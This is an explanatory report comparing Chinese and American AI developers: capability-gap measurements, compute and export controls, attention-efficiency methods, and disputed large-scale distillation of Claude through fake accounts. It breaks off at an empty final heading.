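# How AI developers in China and the United States differ on development and safety

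## The developers, their stated aims and the gap between them

Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of the world's frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability reached so far. Companies in both countries make similar chatbots, programming assistants, and agents that carry out long tasks on a computer. The companies differ in how they release their work, what they say about its dangers, and how much compute they have. Compute is the computing power, mostly from specialised chips, that trains, tests and runs models. In late 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower growth in capabilities, while senior Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown. The gap between the two countries' best models is part of that dispute. Zilan Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario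 Amodei, as arguing that American companies can slow down only by as much as they lead.

### How a model is made

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a program that uses them to produce text. Training sets the numbers. The first stage, and for years the largest, is pretraining, in which the developer runs huge quantities of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model tries tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Qian cites estimates by the analysis firm SemiAnalysis that everything after pretraining took about 5% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute in early 2024. The firm projects that this share will reach 55% in late 2026, while pretraining's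 share falls from 67% to 7% over the same period.

Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, made Kimi K3.1 Pro largely by reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, Moonshot started from its July model, Kimi K3, trained it on tasks from hundreds of fields and replaced some of its internal layers with ones that need less computation. On Agent Arena, a ranking based on how real users react during long tasks, K3.1 Pro was 5.1% above the average model, compared with 0.9% for K3.

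When a developer releases a model, it can keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which makes the model closed, or it can publish open weights, which anyone may download, run and modify. AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* explains that developers who publish weights usually keep the training data and code to themselves.

Distillation and recursive self-improvement also come up repeatedly in arguments between the countries. Distillation is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Anthropic has accused three Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek, of distilling Claude on a large scale, according to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*. Recursive self-improvement is AI helping to build a better AI, which then helps to build the next. It is "full" when the process no longer needs humans. Developers in both countries say their models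 already speed up their research, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

### The companies

Anthropic makes the Claude models, and OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it. Both get their money from venture capital and from customers who pay for access to closed models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) summarises an analysis by the research firm RedMonk, which says the two have to sell at a profit and keep growing to justify valuations of close to a trillion dollars. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, builds Gemini, and Meta builds Muse. Advertising pays for both, and Google also uses its models to bring customers to its cloud business. Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, makes the Grok models. OpenAI and Google have published the weights of gpt-oss and Gemma, which are smaller than their best models. Meta was once the leading American publisher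 of open weights with Llama, but it switched to closed models with Muse Spark.

In China, Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, makes the Qwen models and, like Google, uses them to win cloud customers. ByteDance, which created TikTok, runs the chatbot Doubao and sells AI services through its cloud platform, Volcano Engine. The other main developers are younger and have less income from other businesses to rely on. DeepSeek, which Liang Wenfeng founded, shook stock markets in January 2025 with R1, a model that cost less than comparable American ones. By Qian's account, DeepSeek had a twentieth as many employees as Anthropic at the end of 2025. It has since reportedly closed a funding round of more than $7 billion, and Moonshot has raised about $2 billion, according to Blaze Media's *Open-source AI is pitched as freedom. What's really in the box?* (2026). MiniMax, in Shanghai, publishes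 open-weight models such as M3.

Z.ai's finances are the easiest to see because it is publicly traded. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded it in Beijing in 2019 as Zhipu AI. It listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, which had risen to $65 billion by mid-July. Its 2025 revenue was $105 million. These figures come from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tests Chinese models.

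According to Brookings, companies that release free weights usually plan to attract developers and then sell support, integration and hosting. RedMonk doubts that this will be enough for start-ups like DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose prospects it rates below those of Anthropic and OpenAI. It adds that the Chinese state supports Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, partly through a national fund of about $8 billion. The US House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) goes further and calls open-weight distribution a deliberate Chinese strategy, backed by state policy and capital, to make other countries dependent. Commercial motives may also play a part, since a newcomer with few foreign customers has enough reason of its own to give its models away.

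### What they say they are building

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits the company to making artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefit all of humanity, and defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Other American developers use different terms, such as Meta's "superintelligence", but similarly aim to build AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental work. Brookings calls the United States "obsessed" with the race to build such systems.

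Chinese policy puts more emphasis on applying AI. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes its use in research, manufacturing, education and health care, and the current five-year plan makes "embodied AI", which includes robots and self-driving cars, a target industry. Brookings finds the same emphasis among companies, which it says compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products and talk less about AGI as a turning point in history. It names two exceptions, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek and Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, who both lead major AI developers. Wu told Alibaba's cloud conference in September 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that the final goal was superintelligence.

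So Beijing's industrial policy does not show that Chinese laboratories lack interest in building the most capable models. Brookings itself attributes their interest in efficiency partly to American export controls and smaller budgets, which keep Chinese companies from competing on compute. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, which suggests that its developer wants more than cheap models that are good enough. Stated aims differ more clearly on who should have access to the most advanced capabilities. Jie Tang, a co-founder of Z.ai, says that developers should open them as widely as possible, a position that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI takes about its best models.

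### Measuring the gap

The capability gap is the time by which the best Chinese models trail the best American ones. Researchers estimate it by finding how much earlier an American model first scored as high as a given Chinese model on the same test.

The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. Epoch AI reports that American developers have built every model at the frontier of this index since 2023. Chinese models have trailed by four to fourteen months, with an average of seven.

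Other groups have measured the gap differently. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) uses Epoch's index to compare the best open-weight models with the best closed ones. In 2026 that is close to comparing China with the United States, since almost all the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro on a set of tests it chose itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) focused on hacking (reported in Dagens PS, *Kinas AI-utvecklare knappar in*). Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, compared models by the length of the tasks they can complete (reported in Tom's Hardware, *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*). The engineer Sebastian Raschka used an index whose tests he keeps the same from year to year (reported in HeadTopics, *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*).

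| Estimate | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | Since 2023 | 7 months on average |
| Edwards and Emberson | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| AISI, in Dagens PS | Chinese and American models, mainly on hacking | July 2026 | About 4 months in some cases |
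| Mozilla, in Tom's Hardware | Open-weight and closed models, by length of task | September 2026 | About 4.4 months |
| Raschka, in HeadTopics | Kimi K3.1 Pro and the first closed model to match it | November 2026 | 64 days |

The estimates differ partly because of the dates they cover and the tests they use. Epoch's seven months is an average that includes the early years, when the gap was at times much wider. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. Developers can tune a model to public questions, or train on them by accident. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, but CAISI placed it nearer to the older GPT-5 in everything except mathematics. The Decoder suspects CAISI of a political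 agenda and notes that independent measurements do not show the widening gap that CAISI reports. This is a fair objection to the claimed trend, but a weaker one to the eight-month figure, which is close to the private benchmark results.

Converting points into months is also difficult. Edwards and Emberson's four-month gap corresponds to eight points. But by Epoch AI's own calculation, the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take about seven months. The mismatch probably arises because the top score rises in jumps. A single American release can pass a Chinese model's score by a wide margin, so the gap is large in points even though little time has passed.

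### Why the summer of 2026 looked like parity

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. It scored 57 on the Intelligence Index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 60 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 59 (Artificial Analysis, *Four frontier launches in eight days*, 2026). It also came first in a ranking of models for building web interfaces (Axios, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results*, 2026). In the same month, Mozilla put the average difference between open and closed models at 3.3 percentage points (Business Standard, *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*). Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, judged that Moonshot was going "toe to toe" with Anthropic and OpenAI on far fewer resources.

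By November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the same index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap had grown from three points to eighteen, although Moonshot's model had improved.

Much of the change comes from the index itself. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) dropped a science test that had become too easy for models, added harder and more realistic tasks, and gave more weight to private questions so that developers could not game the score. Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by three points in July and by six, 50 to 44, on version 4.3 of the index, in results that The Code reproduces. That lead could have grown without any change to either model. Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53, adding another three points to the American lead. Points from different versions are not equivalent, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the harder tests mattered about as much as the newer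 model.

The size of the gap also depends on which subjects are tested. Artificial Analysis's index now averages nine tests in four equally weighted groups: office work, coding, science and general ability. In the results released with its weights, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on one of these tests, Terminal-Bench 4.0, which covers work at a computer's command line, against 57.9% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. On another, HLE-Diamond, a set of a thousand hard reasoning and knowledge questions, it scored 39.4%, against 55.1% for Fable 5.1 and 65.8% for Astra. Someone who cares mainly about routine programming could reasonably call the models equal, but they are not equal in scientific reasoning. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) also found K3 significantly below the most recent frontier models at hacking.

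K3's launch-day ranking also made it look stronger because rivals had not yet responded. By mid-September it had fallen from third place to ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), in which the China scholar Samm Sacks nevertheless calls the gap "narrow and fragile". Even at launch, Raschka's method puts K3 95 days behind the first closed model with an equal score, so a three-point gap on an index can correspond to a lag of about three months.

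All the figures in months count from release dates, but a company that spends months testing a model, or keeps it for its own staff, has the capability well before the public does. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 on Epoch's index, slightly below the 146.8 of OpenAI's o3, though the margins of error overlap. DeepSeek-V3.2 came out on 1 December 2025, seven and a half months after o3's release on 16 April, but more than eleven months after OpenAI announced o3 on 20 December 2024. OpenAI may have improved o3 between announcement and release, so the true lag could lie between those two figures. Chinese developers also have models before they publish them. Raschka's count starts from the day the weights appear, which adds about twelve days to Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag. If American companies hold their best models back for longer than Chinese companies do, Chinese laboratories are further behind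 than the release dates suggest.

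## Computing power, efficiency and learning from rivals' models

Chinese developers trail the American frontier by months, although the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank in Washington, estimates that American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute. Chinese developers make up for some of this gap by raising algorithmic efficiency, the capability they get from a given amount of compute, and by learning from American models. People who follow the industry disagree about how much each contributes. If efficiency contributes more, Chinese laboratories could keep pace whatever American companies did, but otherwise they need better American models to copy.

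### The size of the difference

ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, presents IFP's figure as a comparison between the two countries' leading laboratories, and adds that it already includes the chips Chinese laboratories rent abroad. 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* gives the same figure for the two countries as a whole. These are different quantities, since a country's AI chips also do plenty of work unrelated to frontier models. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that argues for tighter export controls, cites a study in which the United States would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened those controls. Stricter controls should produce a higher ratio, but 11 is lower than IFP's 16, which assumes looser ones. The two studies therefore probably count different chips or different years, and 16 is best read as a rough figure.

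Analysts at the bank UBS, cited by Mint, put the combined capital spending of China's internet leaders in 2025 at about $57 billion, roughly a tenth of what their American peers spent. Much of that went into AI. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, each of the American technology giants has more advanced chips than all its Chinese competitors put together.

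Chinese researchers have been frank about the shortage. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Tang Jie of Zhipu (now Z.ai) said, "The truth may be that the gap is actually widening." Zhipu sold shares to the public that month, so the remark was unlikely to help the company. Justin Lin, who then led the development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of any Chinese company overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American companies devote a massive amount of compute to next-generation research, "whereas we are stretched thin", because serving customers takes up most of Alibaba's resources. Yao Shunyu, who had left OpenAI to lead Tencent's AI work, was more hopeful. The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* reports that he thought China could realistically catch up in three to five years, though he named chip manufacturing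 as the main obstacle.

Lin's point means that the gap in total compute understates the gap in research compute. Suppose an American company uses half its compute for research, and a Chinese company with a sixteenth as much compute uses a fifth. The American company would have 40 times as much compute for research. These shares are invented, but if any company must serve its customers first, a shortage of compute will affect its experiments most.

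Limited computing power also affects customers. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* reports that Moonshot's Kimi K2 ran so slowly at its launch in July 2025 that users complained, and the company joked about the complaints on X. DeepSeek reportedly delayed a model in the same period to avoid similar problems.

### Export controls and rented chips

The United States bans the sale of its most advanced AI chips to China. The American and Dutch governments also keep the best chip-making machines out of China, and since December 2024 American rules have blocked sales of the very fast memory that AI chips need. 80,000 Hours estimates that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the output of Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

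Domestic chips are also individually weaker. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* puts Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. DeepSeek tried Huawei and other domestic chips for its new flagship model in 2025, found the results unacceptable and turned to Nvidia for part of the training, according to Mint's sources. Zhipu did better with a smaller project, training an image generator only on Huawei chips.

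Most of China's AI still depends on American hardware. 80,000 Hours expects American chips to supply about two thirds of Chinese AI compute by the end of 2027. Some of these chips arrive legally. The US government approved sales of Nvidia's H200 in January 2026, although the Chinese government told companies to hold off buying them to protect its own chip industry. Chinese firms have also bought more than a million graphics cards that fall just below the export limits. Smugglers bring in other chips, but the largest channel has been renting chips in foreign data centres, which the export controls did not cover. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet to the 300 or so servers they had rented could have taken months. According to Chris McGuire in CFR's *The latest in U.S.-China AI competition*,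 the White House has said that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on banned chips in Thailand.

On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close the rental route. Its new rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides a company headquartered in China with more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, counted across linked sites. That equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). If the servers in Malaysia held the usual eight chips each, the four engineers had about three times that number of chips.

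The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the United States. It does not ban rentals outright. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that officials will judge applications case by case. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes a 90-day transition for existing arrangements, which would end around mid-February 2027.

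Tom's Hardware summarises reports that by late November Zhipu had pushed back its release calendar for lack of chips, while data centres elsewhere in Asia had idle capacity. If both reports are right, data centre operators stopped renting to Chinese customers well before the transition ended.

### Getting more from each chip

Some of the best-known Chinese work on efficiency concerns attention, the part of a language model that relates each word to the words before it. A model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each new token, every layer compares the current position with all the text so far, using two lists of numbers for each earlier token. The first, called a key, is used to calculate how relevant the token is, and the second, called a value, carries the token's content. The software stores these lists in the chip's memory, in the key-value cache, to avoid recomputing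 them at every step. The cache grows with every token, so in long conversations a chip can run out of memory well before it runs out of capacity for arithmetic, and then it can serve fewer users.

DeepSeek introduced multi-head latent attention in its May 2024 paper on the V2 model. The model learns to compress each token's keys and values into one much shorter list of numbers, stores only that list, and uses it to compare tokens.

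The dimensions in DeepSeek's paper show how much memory this saves. Each layer of V2 makes 128 comparisons in parallel, through components called attention heads, and each head uses a key and a value of 128 numbers each. In the standard design, a layer would store 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers for every token. V2 stores 576, about one fifty-seventh as many: 512 for the compressed list and 64 that help to track the token's position. With 60 layers and two bytes per number, a token takes up about 3.9 megabytes in the standard design and 69 kilobytes in DeepSeek's. For a text of 128,000 tokens, the standard cache would take up about 503 gigabytes and DeepSeek's about 9. An Nvidia H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the standard cache would fill more than six of these chips, not counting the memory needed for the model itself.

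This comparison slightly overstates DeepSeek's improvement, because by 2024 many developers had already reduced the storage needed by the standard design by letting groups of heads share their keys and values. DeepSeek's earlier 67-billion-parameter model did this and stored 194,560 numbers per token across all its layers. V2's new method stored 34,560, fewer by a factor of between five and six. DeepSeek's headline figure, a cache 93.3% smaller than the earlier model's, also reflects the use of fewer bits for each number.

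Even with compression, the model has an entry to read for every earlier token. Sparse attention reduces how many it reads. In DeepSeek's V3.2, a lightweight component called an indexer gives each earlier token a rough relevance score, and the model makes the full comparison only with the 2,048 highest-scoring tokens. In a text of a million tokens, that would be about 0.2% of the total. The indexer still has to score all million tokens in every layer, however, and at such lengths this scoring becomes a large part of the computation.

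Z.ai's GLM-5.2 reduces this remaining computation with a method called IndexShare, in which layers share an index instead of each building its own. The state newspaper Global Times reports that IndexShare cuts the computation per token by a factor of about 2.9 at a length of a million tokens. The saving should be smaller for short texts, where the indexer does little computation.

These methods make models cheaper to run, which increasingly makes them cheaper to train as well. In reinforcement learning, a model must generate many attempts at each task before the developer can score them, so faster generation also speeds up this stage of training.

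The effect on the cost of a task is harder to determine. GLM-5.2 costs about one sixth as much as comparable American models, according to Global Times, but the figure comes from an opinion article arguing that American export controls have failed. The cost of a task also depends on how many tokens the model uses. Claude Fable, for example, costs $50 per million tokens of output, according to Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026), so a task on which it writes 20,000 tokens costs a dollar. A model at a sixth of the price would do the task for 17 cents if it wrote the same amount, but for 50 cents if it needed three times as many tokens, and it might fail more often. Prices also depend on competition. Anyone may host an open-weight model, which pushes its price down towards the cost of running it, whereas the owner of the best closed model can charge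 more. The sixfold difference in price is therefore weak evidence of how efficient the engineering is.

### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Global Times argues that the chip shortage has made Chinese laboratories more efficient, because those that cannot buy more chips have to find other ways to improve their models. Some evidence supports this. The company that developed multi-head latent attention had good reason to save memory, and AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, says that Chinese laboratories lead the world in research on model efficiency.

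The objection is that discovering efficient methods takes compute. Researchers have to test each idea for a better training method, usually at several sizes and against several alternatives, and most ideas fail. Anthropic therefore argues that algorithmic improvements depend on compute and multiply its effect, but cannot replace it. This conclusion serves Anthropic's interests because it supports the export controls the company lobbies for. But Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, also sees little reason to expect laboratories with limited compute to find software innovations faster than those with a lot. ChinaTalk adds that American innovations far outnumber Chinese ones.

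A defender of the Chinese laboratories can reply that they do not need to find more, because discoveries spread. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* describes how this happens when researchers gossip, change jobs, or reconstruct a method from what a rival has made public. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. Several laboratories built reasoning models soon after OpenAI showed with o1 that the approach worked. Knowing that something is possible helps a team a good deal in deciding which of its many ideas to give compute to next.

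This reply explains how Chinese developers keep up, but not how they could gain a lasting advantage, since their own discoveries spread just as easily. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Western researchers have adopted some of them, according to Mint. If DeepSeek makes its chips twice as productive and its American rivals copy the method, both sides double their effective compute and the ratio stays at 16. To close the gap by efficiency alone, Chinese laboratories would have to remain about 16 times as efficient as American ones. Nobody has produced evidence of so large a difference, although AI agents that optimise chips and code could change how quickly either side finds new efficiency gains.

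### Learning from a stronger model

Distillation reduces the need for compute more directly. The developer of a weaker model, the student, trains it on only the useful answers from a stronger model, the teacher. In reinforcement learning, a model may need many failed attempts to find a solution, and often learns only whether its final answer was right. A student trained on the teacher's worked solutions can learn from each step, and the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed attempts. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because the result of one expensive query can be used repeatedly, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

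DeepSeek measured the effect of learning from a stronger model in its January 2025 paper on R1. Its researchers trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science, and it scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, a set of American competition problems. They trained another copy to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without reinforcement learning, and it scored 72.6%. Hindustan Times reported a similar result from a study published in July 2026, in which a small DeepSeek model's score on a popular mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it learned from 800,000 of a stronger model's examples.

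The R1 experiment is limited evidence about copying Claude or ChatGPT. DeepSeek was distilling its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas American companies now hide their models' full reasoning from customers. The student model was also far smaller than R1 and scored below R1's 79.8%. DeepSeek concluded in its paper that going beyond the current limits of AI might still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

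Distillation is common. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* says that frontier laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for customers. Chinese researchers have also written openly about using American models. In a November 2024 paper cited by The Straits Times, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for a Qwen model. Alibaba researchers published a similar project with GPT-4 in April 2025.

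The dispute is over learning from rivals' models secretly, on a large scale and to build a competing product. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026) told the US Senate that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all regard this as a breach of their terms of service, which makes it a matter of contract. Export controls do not help much. Kevin Wolf, a former official in charge of them, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model does not count as exporting it.

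### The accusations and the replies

Anthropic made its first detailed accusation in February 2026, saying that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for roughly 13 million of the exchanges, mostly about programming, according to ChinaTalk. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used 25,000 fake accounts for 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware (*Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*).

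Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) later gave much larger numbers and accused seven Chinese laboratories. Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026) gives the totals for four of the laboratories. The daily averages below are calculated from those totals.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
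| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | June and July | 56,000 |

The June and September figures for Alibaba cover overlapping months, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. The training value of an exchange is also hard to judge. Alibaba's total is nearly 190 times the number of examples in DeepSeek's R1 experiment, but one programming task can take dozens of exchanges, and a developer may discard most of them. Nearly all the activity involved Claude models below Anthropic's most capable tier, so the developers copying them were mostly learning from models already behind the frontier. The September report mentions only one distillation case involving the top tier, Fable or Mythos-class models.

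Anthropic's numbers come from its own logs, and the company wants Congress to outlaw the practice. But OpenAI and Google have reported similar campaigns against their models. On 8 September, several American agencies, including the FBI and the National Security Agency, named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. The agencies said the activity went back to at least late 2024 and that the Chinese government probably knew about it.

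Most public denials have come from the Chinese government. The Commerce Ministry called the accusations groundless and a pretext for an American monopoly, according to The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’*. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including Americans. The companies have said less. Moonshot declined to comment on the September advisory, and Alibaba did not answer a Chinese newspaper's questions about the June accusation. But Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories, which it does not name, reject the idea that distillation explains their progress, a narrower claim than denying they ever used it.

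Critics also accuse Anthropic of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, a competitor, pointed out that Anthropic had itself paid to settle claims over its training data. Global Times' *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* puts the settlement at $1.5 billion, which Anthropic agreed to pay to authors whose books it had used without permission. This is a fair point about the ethics of taking other people's work, but it has no bearing on whether the Chinese companies sent the queries or how much they gained from them.

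### How much distillation is worth

Opinions differ widely on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that outsiders overstate the effect. It says examples from frontier models give a new model's reasoning a good start but are far from the main driver of Chinese progress. The China researcher Kyle Chan told a congressional committee in April that distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent, and that American researchers recognise genuine innovations in Chinese papers. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*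 examined Anthropic's account of what the three companies used Claude for in the February case and judged the impact "very mixed".

IFP has tried to estimate how much distillation helps Chinese laboratories. Based on how capabilities have grown with compute in the past, it calculates that the American advantage of 16 times as much compute should produce a lead of about 13 months. A 16-fold advantage is four doublings, so each doubling is worth 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months. IFP then estimates, partly from DeepSeek's R1 experiments, that distillation recovers about 6.5 months, or two doublings. Distillation therefore helps Chinese laboratories about as much as four times as many chips would, as 80,000 Hours puts it. The remaining lead is 6.5 months, close to the average of seven that Epoch AI has measured.

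The same rate can be applied to other ratios:

| American compute advantage | Doublings | Expected lead from compute alone |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2 | 6.5 months |
| 11 times | 3.5 | 11 months |
| 16 times | 4 | 13 months |
| 40 times | 5.3 | 17 months |

The result is not very sensitive to the compute ratio. Raising the ratio from 11 to 16 adds only two months to the lead, because each further month takes more compute than the last.

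The estimate is more sensitive to the value of a doubling, which IFP assumes is the same at every level. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* had earlier estimated that ten times the compute was worth one to two years. Ten times is about 3.3 doublings, so each doubling would be worth 3.6 to 7.2 months, and a sixteenfold advantage 14 to 29 months. If the higher figure were right, Chinese laboratories would be making up nearly two years somehow, and distillation of the kind IFP describes could explain only part of that.

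The calculation also assumes that both sides use their compute equally well. If Chinese laboratories were twice as efficient, they would in effect be three doublings behind, and the expected lead would be 9.75 months. Distillation would then need to explain only the difference of about three months between the expected lead and the observed gap. The observed gap is also uncertain. ChinaTalk adds two months to it to account for the time that American companies hold back finished models, which would make the true lead nine months. If compute alone predicted a 13-month lead, distillation would need to explain the other four months.

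IFP's remainder agrees with Epoch AI's average, which is encouraging but only weak support, because several combinations of efficiency, copying and months per doubling would produce a gap of about seven months. IFP also relies partly on the R1 experiment, in which small models learned from a teacher model with none of its output hidden. Hindustan Times reports that Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington reached a similar conclusion, that the gap could almost double without distillation. About six months seems a reasonable central guess, but the evidence does not rule out about three.

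### The wider advantage of following

Distillation is only one way a follower saves money. ChinaTalk prefers the word "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another meets less wind. American laboratories pay high prices for the newest training data and for the simulated tasks they use in reinforcement learning. Suppliers often sell the same material more widely a few months later for far less. A follower can also read about techniques that have already worked, steal them, or hire people who have used them.

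The saving could be large. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of the models it released. Most of the rest paid for experiments, synthetic data and basic research. A competitor that knows which experiments succeeded can skip many of the others. DeepSeek's well-known training cost of about $6 million likewise covered only the final training of its V3 model and left out the earlier research.

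ChinaTalk's author therefore suspects that the total benefit of following is somewhat larger than IFP's 6.5 months. The estimate is relevant to what would happen if American companies slowed down, because a follower loses this benefit once it catches up.

Some Chinese executives worry about the same limit. In July 2026 Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, banned its AI division from distilling any outside company's models. AI Under Heaven reports that the Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased his reason as being that copying Claude would at best let ByteDance keep closing the gap, and would make it difficult to truly surpass the leader. The Information, an American publication, reported another motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. Both may be true, because ByteDance is so exposed to American politics.

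Zhang acknowledged that doing without distillation was causing ByteDance to fall behind, according to Hindustan Times, which notes that the company has enough other income to offer inferior models for a time. Moonshot and DeepSeek lack such income. Zhang's admission is some of the best evidence that distillation matters, because it comes from a Chinese executive with no reason to exaggerate its value. However, ByteDance had officially forbidden the distillation of closed models since 2023, so it is unclear how much its practice changed in July.

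### American countermeasures

American companies have made copying harder. Anthropic and OpenAI hide their models' full reasoning and look for patterns of use that suggest distillation, and Anthropic charges for suspicious requests even when Claude refuses them. Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) describes how the two companies and Google also coordinate their defences. According to Anthropic, early evidence shows distillers collecting 90 to 99% less data, and the measures may cost the company 5 to 7% of its revenue. It also expects attackers to find ways around them. Resellers in China offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data. Companies also cannot hide everything, because a customer who pays for a working program has to receive it.

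The US government has mostly issued warnings so far. In an April memo, the White House called the practice unacceptable, and members of Congress have introduced bills against it. In July Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions would be "on the table" for covert campaigns that amounted to theft. China's Commerce Ministry has promised countermeasures if the US acts. One person told Reuters that Chinese developers have asked their own industry regulator where ordinary use of a foreign model ends and organised collection begins.

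If the defences hold and IFP's estimate is right, Chinese laboratories that lose access to American models should fall further behind over the following months, towards a lag of about a year. Tom's Hardware already mentions a possible gap of nine months. But the rental rule arrived within weeks of the new defences, so if a laboratory loses access to both models and chips, it will not be clear which loss mattered more. ByteDance, which says it chose to stop learning from American models, may be a more useful test of the estimate.

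## Using AI to build better AI

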